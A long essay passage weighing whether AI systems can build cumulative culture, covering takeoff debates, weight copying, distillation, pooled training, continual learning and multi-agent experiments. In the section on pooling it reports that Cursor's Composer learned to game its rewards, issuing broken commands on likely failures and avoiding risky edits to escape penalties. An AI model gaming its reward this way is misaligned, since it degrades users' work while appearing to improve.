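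This assumes that what matters is having the contents of a culture. Steven Byrnes gives the best reply in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, from January 2025. In his account, knowledge grows as people generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those without limit. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody gave them anything new to read.

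Byrnes argued that the public AI models of the time did the first part well but did not do all three to any significant degree. A person can permanently drop a false belief, and a new edition of a textbook can leave out an old mistake. A model could correct itself during a conversation, but the correction was lost when the conversation ended. It could therefore hold much of human culture without having the process that produced it.

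He also noted that AI had not yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. AI systems have since proved several, so they can clearly go well beyond what people have written. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because software can check every step of a proof. Byrnes's harder examples are law, moral philosophy and running a business, where people must judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense.

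Even if models still lack part of the process of cumulative culture, they need not gain it suddenly. People already supply much of that part when they decide which of a model's answers to keep and build on. AI could take over this work little by little, and progress would then speed up gradually. The argument that models already have culture is therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in AI's access to what humans know, but much weaker evidence against a jump in how fast AI adds to that knowledge.

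### A step that can happen only once

Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that humans differ from chimpanzees in two ways that no later species or machine can repeat. Humans went from no symbolic language to one in which they could develop science, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Physicists can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so an AI could only refine such predictions. People also already harvest energy and store information, so an AI could do more of both but could not be the first.

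Vinding adds that both steps took place mostly between early humans and people today, through thousands of years of exchange between many brains and the tools they made. If so, we should not expect a better "brain" in one machine to produce a comparable leap by itself. Vinding's account fits the late rise of human power better than Yudkowsky's does. One of Vinding's supporting examples, that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, has not held up, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Other animals also did not start from exactly zero, if Congo chimpanzees improved their toolsets over several generations.

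He also questions the common view that all humans sit close together on the scale of intelligence and that AI will soon shoot past them. A beginner at chess has a rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. But chess is a closed game with a limit on how well anyone can play, and nobody has shown that science or business has a limit so close to the level of the best humans.

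Yudkowsky had already answered the single-step claim in 2013. He accepts that humans may have crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, but suggests they may be only 1 percent of the way past it. People pass on skills slowly and badly through speech and writing, whereas AI systems could copy whole skills from one to another and make thousands of copies of their best thinker.

He then acknowledges a counterargument. Even if a thousand individuals who pass on 1 percent of what they know can outdo 100 million who pass on nothing, a thousand who pass on everything might not outdo 100 million who pass on 1 percent. Going from no sharing to 1 percent could easily matter more than going from 1 percent to 100 percent. If a group's output is its size times the output of each member, perfect sharing would have to make each member 100,000 times as productive for the smaller group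 to match the larger one.

Yudkowsky offers the printing press as a counterexample. He argues that it brought greater returns than speech or writing had, even though it improved an existing way of passing on knowledge. The example is suggestive, though the industrial growth that followed also depended on coal and other things. The simple model of teachers and pupils supports his view too, because in it a skill's expected lifetime rises fastest as copying approaches perfection. AI developers could also make more than a thousand copies. A large improvement to cumulative culture could still matter enormously, even though Vinding is right that nobody can invent it twice.

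### How the accounts differ

Most of these writers disagree about AI because they disagree about what happened to humans. Pope and Kulveit come closest to agreeing about the human case, since both give culture a central role, but they disagree about whether anyone understands it well enough to say that AI is different.

| Author | What caused the human leap | Does AI share the cause? | Takeoff implied |
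|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A small change made individual brains much more general | Yes, and AI could also redesign itself | Fast, perhaps with little warning |
| Christiano | Natural selection began to favour culture late | No, because developers select for usefulness throughout | Gradual, over years |
| Ngo | Uncertain, but culture may have needed other abilities first | Possibly, and developers may overlook simple changes | Uncertain, with jumps possible |
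| Pope | People began to pass on learning that animals lose at death | No, because developers keep what training produces | Evolution is no evidence for a fast one, but AI-driven AI research could cause one |
| Kulveit | Unknown, but perhaps a new search process among ideas | Unknown | A sudden change remains possible |
| Byrnes | People could generate, select and build on ideas without limit | Only partly, as of January 2025 | Possibly fast once AI can do all three |
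| Vinding | Language and technology built up over thousands of years | No, because the first step can't happen again | A sudden takeoff by one system is unlikely |

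## How AI systems could pass on what they learn

People pass on knowledge by showing it, explaining it or writing it down, and each learner then has to rebuild it in their own brain. AI developers have more direct methods. A language model is a neural network, and what it learns in training is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Developers can copy these numbers, so this knowledge is easy to pass on. What the model learns after training mostly stays in its context, the text it can read during one conversation, and is lost when the conversation ends.

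### Copying a model and imitating one

The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, calls a computation mortal if it depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, because the knowledge dies with the hardware. Computation in a brain is mortal in this sense, but a digital model's is not, since its weights work the same way on any suitable machine.

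Copying an AI model's weights is an ordinary file transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 27 minutes. The copy is exact, and in the simple model of teachers and pupils, a skill copied this accurately never dies out. The main expense is running the copies, because each one needs computer chips.

Companies already build on each other's weights. Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, based its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had released for anyone to download. Cursor got everything Moonshot's training had put into the weights without repeating that training. But this method transfers the whole model, so it can't add what one model has learned to another existing model.

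Distillation is closer to human teaching. Developers collect one model's answers to a large number of prompts and train a second model to predict those answers, adjusting its weights whenever it gets them wrong. The two models can differ in size and design, and developers often use the method to make small, cheap versions of large models. The second model learns only what the collected answers reveal, and learns it imperfectly. Hinton says people learn in much the same way, by mimicking someone else's outputs, and calls education "a slow and painful process".

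### Pooling what many copies learn

Identical copies can also divide up the learning. Each copy trains on different data and calculates how its weights should change. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so each benefits from data that only one of them processed. Developers train large models this way, using many machines. According to a summary by Stellar Moments, Hinton compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and end up knowing what all thousand courses taught.

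In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits each time they share what they have learned. The Stellar Moments summary puts a spoken sentence at roughly 100 bits. At that rate, a trillion bits would take 10 billion sentences, or nearly 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds. This comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because most of those bits carry little that is new. A sentence can also teach a knowledgeable listener far more than its length suggests. For example, "The bridge is out" is enough for a driver who knows the roads to change the whole route.

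Averaging works only while the copies are nearly the same. Copies that have been learning separately for a long time may store the same skill in different connections, and the average may preserve neither version.

Cursor avoids this problem by collecting experience from many users and applying it to one central model. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the steps:

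1. Programmers use the current version of Composer, and Cursor gathers billions of tokens from these sessions.
2. Cursor turns the programmers' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit.
3. The training system adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new version for signs that it has got worse, then releases it.

The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.3 percent, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.1 percent, and the model responded about 10 percent faster. Cursor had earlier used a similar cycle of about two hours for Tab, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

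These gains are useful but modest, and they come from work where the user usually reacts within an hour. Pooling can also spread bad habits as efficiently as good ones, because a flawed update reaches every user of the model. Cursor originally threw out any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

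### Notes, programs and successors

Models can also leave each other written records. Some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) save lessons in files or keep a skill library, a collection of small programs written for one task that they can reuse in others. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a rule for online shopping that tells an agent to check the order history before retrying a checkout that timed out after payment. Anyone can inspect such a rule, correct it or give it to a different model, which is hard to do with knowledge stored in a model's weights. At present, though, records usually belong to one system, which adds to and searches them but seldom checks or combines them. Gao and colleagues propose a shared store that would outlast any one agent and record where each rule came from and when it applies.

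AI systems can copy a note perfectly, but its writer may have left out what mattered. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Henrich, compares learning from such notes to teaching the saxophone by having each student make one attempt and then write instructions for the next. No beginner could play well after only reading the instructions, however good they became.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much AI systems improve with experience. In one of six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and halfway through, the labels change. The researchers compared each system's average score when it could use its earlier experience, *r*ₑ, with its score when it started every question fresh, *r*₀. With *r*ₘₐₓ as the highest possible score, the gain is

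(rₑ − r₀) / (rₘₐₓ − r₀).

Across all six tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, improved the most with experience when its full history was left in the context. It gained about 25 percent of the points available above its starting score, equivalent to rising from 40 to 55 out of 100. The same model gained 18 percent when it relied on notes it had written for itself. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 9 percent and cost the most to run. Systems often gave too much weight to the latest cases or failed to revise early conclusions after feedback had shown them to be wrong.

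Stronger models have come out since, so the exact figures are probably out of date, but the ranking still suggests that condensing experience into notes loses something useful. These systems did build on what they had learned earlier, though they lost much of it along the way.

Finally, developers can train a new model partly on the work of earlier ones. This can fail if nobody filters the work. Suppose a model gives answer A to a question 60 percent of the time and answer B 40 percent. A successor that perfectly learns from a fair sample of these answers will also split 60 to 40, so it will be no more accurate. Developers often sample in a way that favours more likely answers. If they do so each time by squaring each probability and rescaling, A's share rises to 69 percent in the first successor, 84 percent in the second and 96 percent in the third. B's share falls to 4 percent, even if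 B is the right answer.

The successor can improve only if something separates good work from bad. Tests and proof checkers can do this automatically for computer code and mathematics, but the evidence on a business strategy may take years to arrive.

| Method | What the learner receives | Accuracy | Time and cost | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaching | What the teacher can show or explain | Variable | Years per pupil | Universal |
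| Copying weights | Everything in the weights | Exact | Minutes or hours, plus chips to run each copy | Routine |
| Distillation | Behaviour visible in chosen outputs | Approximate | A training run for each new model | Routine |
| Pooling updates | Changes to the weights | High while copies are alike | About five hours per cycle for Composer | Routine in training, and in products such as Composer; merging copies that have diverged is mostly a proposal |
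| Notes and skill libraries | What the writer put into words or code | Exact text, incomplete content | Cheap to copy, but each reader has to process it | In use, mostly within one system |
| Training a successor | Selected work of earlier models | Depends on the filter | A large training run | In use alongside human writing |

AI populations can also grow much faster than human ones. A person needs about two decades of care and schooling, while a new copy of a model has all the original's abilities from the start. A model's knowledge also doesn't depend on who survives. The Polar Inuit lost the kayak when an epidemic killed the people who could build it, but a company with a backup of its model can restore every skill in the weights. However, what one copy works out during a conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends.

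### Patel's argument about pooled experience

That loss is central to Patel's forecast. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argues that employees are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and improve with practice, more than for their raw intelligence. Models at the time improved during a session, then lost what they had learned. They lacked continual learning, in which an AI system retains what it learns from use after training.

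Patel expects AI to become much more valuable once it can learn on the job as people do. Copies of one model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learned. Ten thousand copies would collect 10,000 years of work experience in a year, and every copy could draw on all of it. In effect, a single AI would be learning every job in the world. Patel thinks it might quickly become a superintelligence even if nobody improved its learning algorithm again. He had earlier complained in *What fully automated firms will look like* that people overlook the collective advantages of AI because these have nothing to do with IQ.

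This is the collective brain argument applied to software, with nearly perfect connections between members. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes how it might work, using a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do jobs, then bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would learn from all of them by distillation. Nobody had built such a system on the scale Patel had in mind.

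Patel also gives reasons to doubt that the growth would run away. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing the others had missed. Extra learners bring diminishing returns in Henrich's formula too. Patel expects continual learning to arrive in stages, beginning with versions that barely work, and he expects rival companies to copy each advance. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does.

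AI developers disagree about the timing. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed the problem was a major obstacle, while Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it was easier than it looked. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that methods for storing new experience in the weights may be closer than most people assume.

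*8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, which Patel published in August 2026, still treated continual learning as a future development, but it put more weight on compounding than he had before. He argued that a better model attracts more users with harder problems, and that their feedback improves it further. He also predicted that companies would release their best models sooner, because a model kept private couldn't learn from public use. He conceded that merging many separately updated copies might be harder than updating one user's copy, but expected developers to solve that too.

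### Objections, and a way around them

In a comment on Patel's first essay on Dwarkesh Podcast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that AI might need enormous amounts of computation to learn from as little experience as people do. He estimated the computation in a human lifetime at about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, more than 3,000 times as much. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computation, companies would already have enough computing power to produce vastly superhuman systems. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to take over AI research before it learns that efficiently.

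Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, also thinks automated research will come before continual learning and produce it much sooner than Patel expects. If they are right, an intelligence explosion would begin with better algorithms, and pooled experience would only add to it.

Another commenter proposed keeping an agent's entire career in its context instead of changing its weights. The commenter estimated that a software engineer's career would fill a context about a million times longer than those of 2025. Reading it would take a prohibitive amount of compute, and current models stop benefiting from extra text long before that.

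Running many copies of an AI system might make up for slow learning by each one. A reader of *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that tens of thousands of copies could gather data so quickly that together they would master new jobs faster than people, even if they needed a thousand times as much data. The same reader noted that this approach has limits, since nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand wars to learn how to win one. Having many learners would help least with skills that take years to show results or that people rarely get to practise.

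The lack of continual learning may also matter less than Patel thinks. Human knowledge has grown for thousands of years although every learner dies, because each generation trains the next. A lineage of models could do the same without any individual copy having to remember anything. If a million copies each worked for a week and saved their best output, their successor could train on the results of about 19,000 years of work.

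This is a good reply to the claim that AI can't accumulate knowledge without continual learning. But it doesn't support Patel's faster version, because the lineage advances only when developers train a new model, and only in areas where they can tell good work from bad. It also leaves out the knowledge Patel cares about most, such as how one editor likes a paragraph to read, which a successor trained for everyone is unlikely to retain.

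### When copying is too good

Accurate copying protects against loss, but improvement also needs variation. In Henrich's formula, exact copying reduces both the loss, *α*, and the spread in learners' results, *β*, to zero, so skill never changes, however many copies there are.

A little variation would fix this. With *α* at zero and *β* at only 0.1, a million learners would gain 1.4 units of skill per generation, about three times what 1,000 people gain with *α* at 7 and *β* at 1. So the formula implies that developers who get rid of copying errors need another source of variation, not that accurate copying is bad for accumulation.

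The number of copies is a poor guide to how many differences a population holds. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, take up the effective population size that Henrich and colleagues had invoked for hunter-gatherers. It compares a real population with an idealised one that loses variation at the same rate and in which every learner picks a teacher at random. If the real population stays at size *N*, its effective size is

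Nₑ = (N − 1) / σ²,

where *σ*² is the variance in how many learners each individual influences. The more unequal people's influence is, the smaller the effective population. History matters too. A population of 1,000 that fell to 10 people ten generations ago has an effective size of only about 92. If one learner in ten invents something new, Deffner and colleagues expect it to hold about 41 variants of a trait, compared with 223 in a population that has always numbered 500.

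They then consider one-to-many transmission, in which everyone learns from the same few individuals. If there are *R* of these teachers, the variance is (*N* − 1)/*R*, and the formula reduces to

Nₑ = R.

A thousand people who all learn from ten teachers have an effective population size of 10. If they all learn from one teacher, it is 1. By this measure, a million copies of one model count as a single individual. Henrich and colleagues had defined effective population size as the number of people who share information, which would make the million copies a very large population. Deffner and colleagues reply that this definition isn't always correct, because how the information passes between people also matters.

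A low effective size doesn't always prevent progress. In Henrich's model, everyone copies the single best person, so the effective size is 1 in every generation, yet skill can still rise. The million copies could also try different things, since they work on different problems and their answers are partly random. If one in ten found something new, there would be 100,000 new ideas. But if all the copies then adopted only the best idea, they would drop the other 99,999.

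That might be fine when the aim is to make one program run faster, but it would be a problem when progress depends on combining separate lines of work, as in the virus game, where fully connected groups settled on one line too soon. Separate populations help in such cases. Deffner and colleagues found that even a little contact between two groups was enough to keep diversity high in both, regardless of their effective sizes.

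Henrich raised similar concerns when Patel asked him whether AI would have superhuman cultural learning. He found the idea interesting and said that he had no strong opinions about it, but he listed several things that a population of AIs might lack:

- Copying errors. Many innovations began when somebody copied a thing wrongly and the result turned out better.
- Chance meetings. A study that tracked mobile phones in Silicon Valley found that companies cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops.
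- Outside shocks. Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises keep forcing people to deal with something new, and Henrich would worry about a system that was too uniform and too sheltered.

Patel answered that AIs could in a sense meet everyone at once, and that a language model's false statements are not so different from creativity. Developers can add random variation whenever they want, but it is useful only if someone can recognise the rare good changes. The same filtering problem limits training on earlier models' work. AIs working in the economy would also encounter many of the shocks that their users do.

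Patel then imagined copying an entire company, such as SpaceX at its most effective, and setting a thousand copies to work on different engineering problems. Henrich worried that a perfect copy of what works today might not work in ten years, when conditions have changed. He thought keeping many different versions would solve this.

There may be few versions of AI models to begin with. In his August 2026 predictions, Patel gives his impression, not a measurement, that there are fewer than five prominent AI "minds" and that they are quite similar because their developers train them on roughly the same data. He expects more variety once models learn from different experiences, but his estimate of the costs suggests that variety could be limited. Chips run a model efficiently only when they process thousands of requests with the same weights at once, more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese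 model. Serving someone with a personal set of weights might take over 100 times as much computation per request. Large organisations could afford their own versions, but most people would probably share one.

Each round of pooling also removes variety, because it makes the copies identical again. Developers could let groups of copies work apart for months before combining what they had learned, as the partly connected groups did in the virus game. But by then the copies might have diverged too far for averaging to work. In that case, developers would have to use distillation or written notes, which work between different models but lose some of what each has learned.

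## Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents can already read each other's notes, copy each other's instructions and train on each other's work. If this makes knowledge compound, groups of agents should outperform agents working alone, and should keep improving. Many papers report that groups do better, but this can happen without any knowledge accumulating. A group uses more computation than one agent, which helps even if the agents share nothing. Language models are also trained on much of what people have written, so a group that seems to discover something may only be recalling it.

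### What a group has to beat

Suppose an agent answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time. If four copies answer separately, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A team of four that scores 60 percent has doubled one agent's score, but someone who ran four agents separately and could recognise a right answer would score 76 percent.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether interaction improves a group's results. It counts the tokens the group used and works out how many separate agents could run on the same number. It then compares the group with one agent, with a majority vote among the separate agents, and with the chance that at least one of those agents was right. No method of choosing among separate answers can beat the last figure, so a group that beats it must have gained something from interacting.

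Groups mostly fail this test when every member sees the whole question. He et al. tried three existing ways of organising agents on six benchmarks, and none beat a majority vote. Tran and Kiela (2026) found in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that single agents match or beat teams on questions that take several steps, if both get the same number of reasoning tokens. They attribute many of the gains reported in earlier papers to uncounted computation. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found that even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied the single agent, at 73.9 percent each.

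Groups do better when each member knows something the others don't. In one benchmark, four copies of Qwen3.8-27B had to make a decision. Each copy had some of the important facts, but the facts they had in common pointed to a wrong answer.

| What the four agents exchanged | Group's score | Separate agents the tokens would buy | Chance that at least one of those is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
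| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that facts were split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Only their private facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

The agents did best when they shared facts but not opinions, because opinions based on half the facts misled the others. But the separate agents in the last column also had only part of the facts. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget scored 94 percent, so the group did only slightly better than one fully informed agent.

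A group has a clearer advantage when there is too much for one agent to read. In another of He and colleagues' tests, three agents divided up a large set of documents and a fourth combined their findings. The team scored 93 percent. When separate agents used the same total number of tokens, there was a 17 percent chance that at least one was right. This fits Tran and Kiela's theory that teams become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of all the text it is given. But the advantage comes from division of labour, and the next group would have to start again from nothing.

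### Copying each other's instructions

Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, let agents build on each other's work over many rounds. Each agent had a skill file, a set of written instructions that it read before doing a task. In every round it could revise its file, copy another agent's, or leave its own unchanged. The agents had to write answers that met several requirements at once, and software could check whether they did. For each of two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5.3-Flash, six groups of five agents did this for 49 rounds after a common start. In other groups, the agents did the same but couldn't see each other's files.

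Improvements built on each other. By the end, 83 percent of the files in use among the GPT-OSS agents, and 57 percent among the GLM agents, came from a revision that had been copied by a second agent and then revised again. Yet at equal computation, GPT-OSS agents that could copy scored only 0.1 percentage points higher than those that could not, and GLM agents only 1.0 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant. The GPT-OSS groups that could copy used a third fewer tokens, partly because an agent that copied a file skipped the 100-example test required for every new revision.

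Copying also reduced variety within the groups. The five files in use at the end of a GPT-OSS run typically all descended from one early revision, whereas agents working alone kept almost five separate lines. In the virus game, fully connected groups of students had similarly settled on one line too early.

A simpler experiment suggests why copying helped so little. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs, and could look at what a peer had just chosen. A conventional algorithm with no language model earned more when it could look. Three language models earned no more in total when they could look, and 30 to 52 percent less per token, though only the largest drop was statistically clear. The options that GPT-OSS-20B agents copied were nearly always better than any they had found themselves, but the agents stopped exploring after copying. Agents based on Qwen3-14B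 sometimes used up their tokens reasoning about copying before they chose anything.

The information was therefore useful, but the models used it badly. When Jha and colleagues let a random rule decide when agents copied skill files, the GLM groups scored 1.6 points higher than agents improving alone with equal computation. This is weak evidence because it is one favourable result among several comparisons. GLM agents that spread four copies over the whole run also finished 2.4 points ahead of agents that made all four early, when their peers had little worth copying. This is a small version of the start-up problem in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, and developers could probably train agents to handle it better.

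### Handing over unfinished work

Agents that work in sequence have to tell their successors what they know. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge gets lost, using 56 small text worlds with invented rules. In one, an agent has to set two dials to match two lamps and then press buttons in the right order, but nothing on the screen explains this. Each attempt, or "life", earns up to five marks.

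In the chain condition, eight agents each played one life and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next agent. In the comparison condition, one agent played all eight lives and remembered everything. The layout changed with each life, so a note was useful only if it contained a general rule. The table gives average marks, which for the chain and the single agent cover only lives 5 to 8.

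| Model | Told nothing | Chain of eight | One agent with memory | Told the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 |

Every chain beat an agent that was told nothing, so knowledge accumulated, and the models can't have known the rules beforehand. But a single agent with the same amount of experience always did better. After eight generations, a chain performed as well as a single agent did after two and a half to four lives. The comparison is equal for experience but not for computation, because the single agent also had a growing history to read.

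Liu then changed one thing at a time on the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost the most. The ordinary chain averaged 1.65 marks there and the single agent 4.24. When each new agent received the full record of earlier lives, the chain averaged 4.29, so changing agents did not itself lower the score. When each new agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the full record, the chain averaged 3.47. About 70 percent of the loss therefore came from writing each note from the previous one rather than from the full record. Some rules become visible only after several lives. A writer who has seen only one life doesn't know which observations matter and leaves out ones that do, and the next agent can't recover them.

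The notes also stopped improving. Those of GPT-6.1 Sol stated 30 percent of a world's facts correctly after the first life and 50 percent after the fifth, then stayed there. A correct fact dropped out of the next note 11 percent of the time, and a missing one appeared 14 percent of the time. If a share *s* of the facts is in the note, losses and gains balance when

0.11s = 0.14(1 − s),

which gives *s* = 0.56, not far above where the notes stalled. Mesoudi's model of human culture has a similar ceiling.

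Asking for evidence or a more structured note made little difference, but allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the chain's average on the same ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83. Chains of people playing unfamiliar video games have done about as well as individuals, though in those games players could pass on routes as well as rules. AI developers can also avoid most of this loss by keeping the full record, which costs little to store, but this is harder when the record is too long for any agent to read.

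### Training on the group's own work

Agents can keep more of what they learn if it changes their weights. Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, tried this with four small models from different developers, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. The models attempted problems separately and checked each other's solutions. A solution entered a shared memory only if every other model accepted it, and among these the models preferred clearer solutions. After collecting 1,024 solutions, all four models trained on them, and the cycle began again with problems matched to the models' current ability.

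Average scores on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points, depending on the model. These gains were 2.9 to 6.5 points larger than those from the best of six methods for improving a model by itself. Checking the work mattered most. The four models' average score rose from 41.5 to 54.8 percent when they trained with the check, but fell to 37.8 percent when the group learned from its own unchecked work.

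Zhuang doesn't report whether the methods used equal computation, and leaves comparisons under fixed budgets to later work. The mixed group improved faster than groups of similar-sized models and reached a higher score before it too levelled off. It is also unclear how much new mathematics the models learned. A model that solves a type of problem one time in three already has most of the knowledge it needs, so training it on checked solutions can make it succeed more often without teaching it any new mathematics. The benchmark problems were all of a familiar kind.

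He and colleagues ran a fairer test of whether each generation builds on the last. Four copies of Qwen3.5-9B practised on 501 problems whose facts were split among them, and trained on the messages that passed an automatic check. The researchers then tested them on 196 new problems and compared each group's score with the chance that at least one of a set of separate base agents, using the same total resources, was right. The base group scored 25 points below that benchmark, the first trained generation 3 points below, and the second 16 points above. A control group that trained only on the base group's messages stayed 3 points below. The second generation therefore gained something from the first that more training on the base group's messages didn't provide.

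These budgets cover the tokens used to answer questions, but not the resources used to produce the training material or to train on it. The agents mainly learned to share facts efficiently, which is a useful but narrow skill.

On a planning task that involved rearranging stacks of blocks, groups of the same model improved for four generations in a row, with accuracy rising from 61 percent to 86, then 94, and ending at 95. The gains shrank because there was little left to improve. Part of the rise may have come from shorter thinking, since 60 percent of the base model's calls hit the token limit and only 34 percent did two generations later. The group did no better than its best member. From the first trained generation on, it submitted a valid plan almost exactly as often as at least one of its four agents found one. In this case, the group mainly produced good training material for its members.

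Runs on two other tasks improved for up to six generations. This shows repeated gains, but knowledge could still stop accumulating after ten generations or a hundred. Simulated cultures often improve at first and level off much later.

### Knowledge the models could not already have had

Invented tasks are the best protection against mistaking recall for discovery. In *GLOSSOGEN*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to treat a sick cube-shaped alien. One agent could see the symptoms and act, and the other had the instructions, which changed every round. They could exchange at most 150 characters during each round, but could discuss their code without limit between rounds. Early experiments had made the patient human, but these failed because the models relied on their medical knowledge.

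Strong models invented codes. One pair using GPT-5.4 eventually wrote "@L12gA" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of the cube for 12 seconds, starting on the left. Two weaker models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, kept writing more or less in English and failed every time under the 150-character limit.

After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one member of each strong pair. The newcomer could read up to ten earlier rounds but not the discussions where the pair had agreed on the code. Success rose by about 1.7 percentage points for each earlier round the newcomer saw. When the newcomer was Llama-3.3-70B, success was about 10 points lower on average, but it still rose with experience, and some pairs did reasonably well. So a model could partly learn a code it couldn't have invented, as the chimpanzees and bumblebees learned skills they had failed to discover.

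Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. Their experiment supports that, but it doesn't show the ingredients working together. It had only one handover, with three runs per setting and widely varying results, and nobody tested whether the newcomers improved the code and passed it on again. A lone agent isn't a useful comparison, because the task is designed to need two agents.

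*A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (Cox and Adams, 2026) avoids the problem of prior knowledge by using simple networks that were not trained on human text. When these networks shared their best guesses about the hidden causes of what they observed, the population could solve problems that most isolated networks couldn't, and its solutions improved step by step. The experiment cleanly demonstrates a ratchet, but in a system far simpler than a language model.

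*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for chemistry and materials science whose full name begins "Cumulative Agentic Skill Creation". With GPT-5, the system solved 93.3 percent of 116 research tasks, compared with 35.4 percent for a basic version of the same model. Huang and colleagues switched off all the system's memory tools for this test, so nothing carried over from one task to the next, and the improvement is not evidence of accumulation. The basic version wrote its code once and ran it once, while the full system could search the web, test its code and fix it, and took more than twice as long. A version with ordinary web search and debugging reached 89.7 percent.

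The system's memory appears only in a demonstration about battery materials. A scientist corrected the agent, explaining for example that it should model one compound by removing the lithium from another. The agent saved the advice and used it in a later conversation to repeat the calculation with other models. The agent therefore retained useful knowledge, but it got that knowledge from a person.

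*Forage V2* (2026) more directly compares agents with and without notes inherited from earlier runs. Agents with notes completed 83 percent of their runs, compared with 50 percent for those without, because they spent less of their limited context on exploring. One researcher ran all the experiments, with few repetitions, and it is unknown whether the notes would still help if conditions changed.

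Groups of agents have also produced new results, which they could not have recalled. Jha and colleagues mention that OpenAI coordinated roughly 10,000 agents on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But to learn how much the agents gained from each other, someone would have to give the same amount of computation to agents that couldn't communicate.

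### Artificial societies

Another approach is to leave agents alone in a simulated world and see whether a culture develops. In *TerraLingua* (2026), 20 agents running the same 32-billion-parameter model had to find food on a grid or die. No agent lived longer than 100 steps, but agents could have offspring and write notes that stayed on the grid for others to read and edit. Each of the eight conditions had five runs of up to 3,000 steps.

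The agents wrote notes that included food maps, rules for sharing energy and political manifestos. Another AI model judged which earlier notes had influenced each new one. In the main condition, the longest chains of influence averaged 175 notes. In a comparison condition where agents could write notes but never read them, the chains stayed short. The notes were also slightly simpler, with a complexity score of 0.60, compared with 0.68 in the main condition.

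This supports the claim that the agents needed shared notes to build on earlier work, though that is unsurprising, since they could hardly build on notes they couldn't read. It is less clear that the culture helped them, because populations that couldn't read notes survived longest, for 2,251 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main condition. *TerraLingua* suggests that this was because they had less to think about. The study didn't measure whether later generations became better at any task, or compare the population with a lone agent using the same amount of computation.

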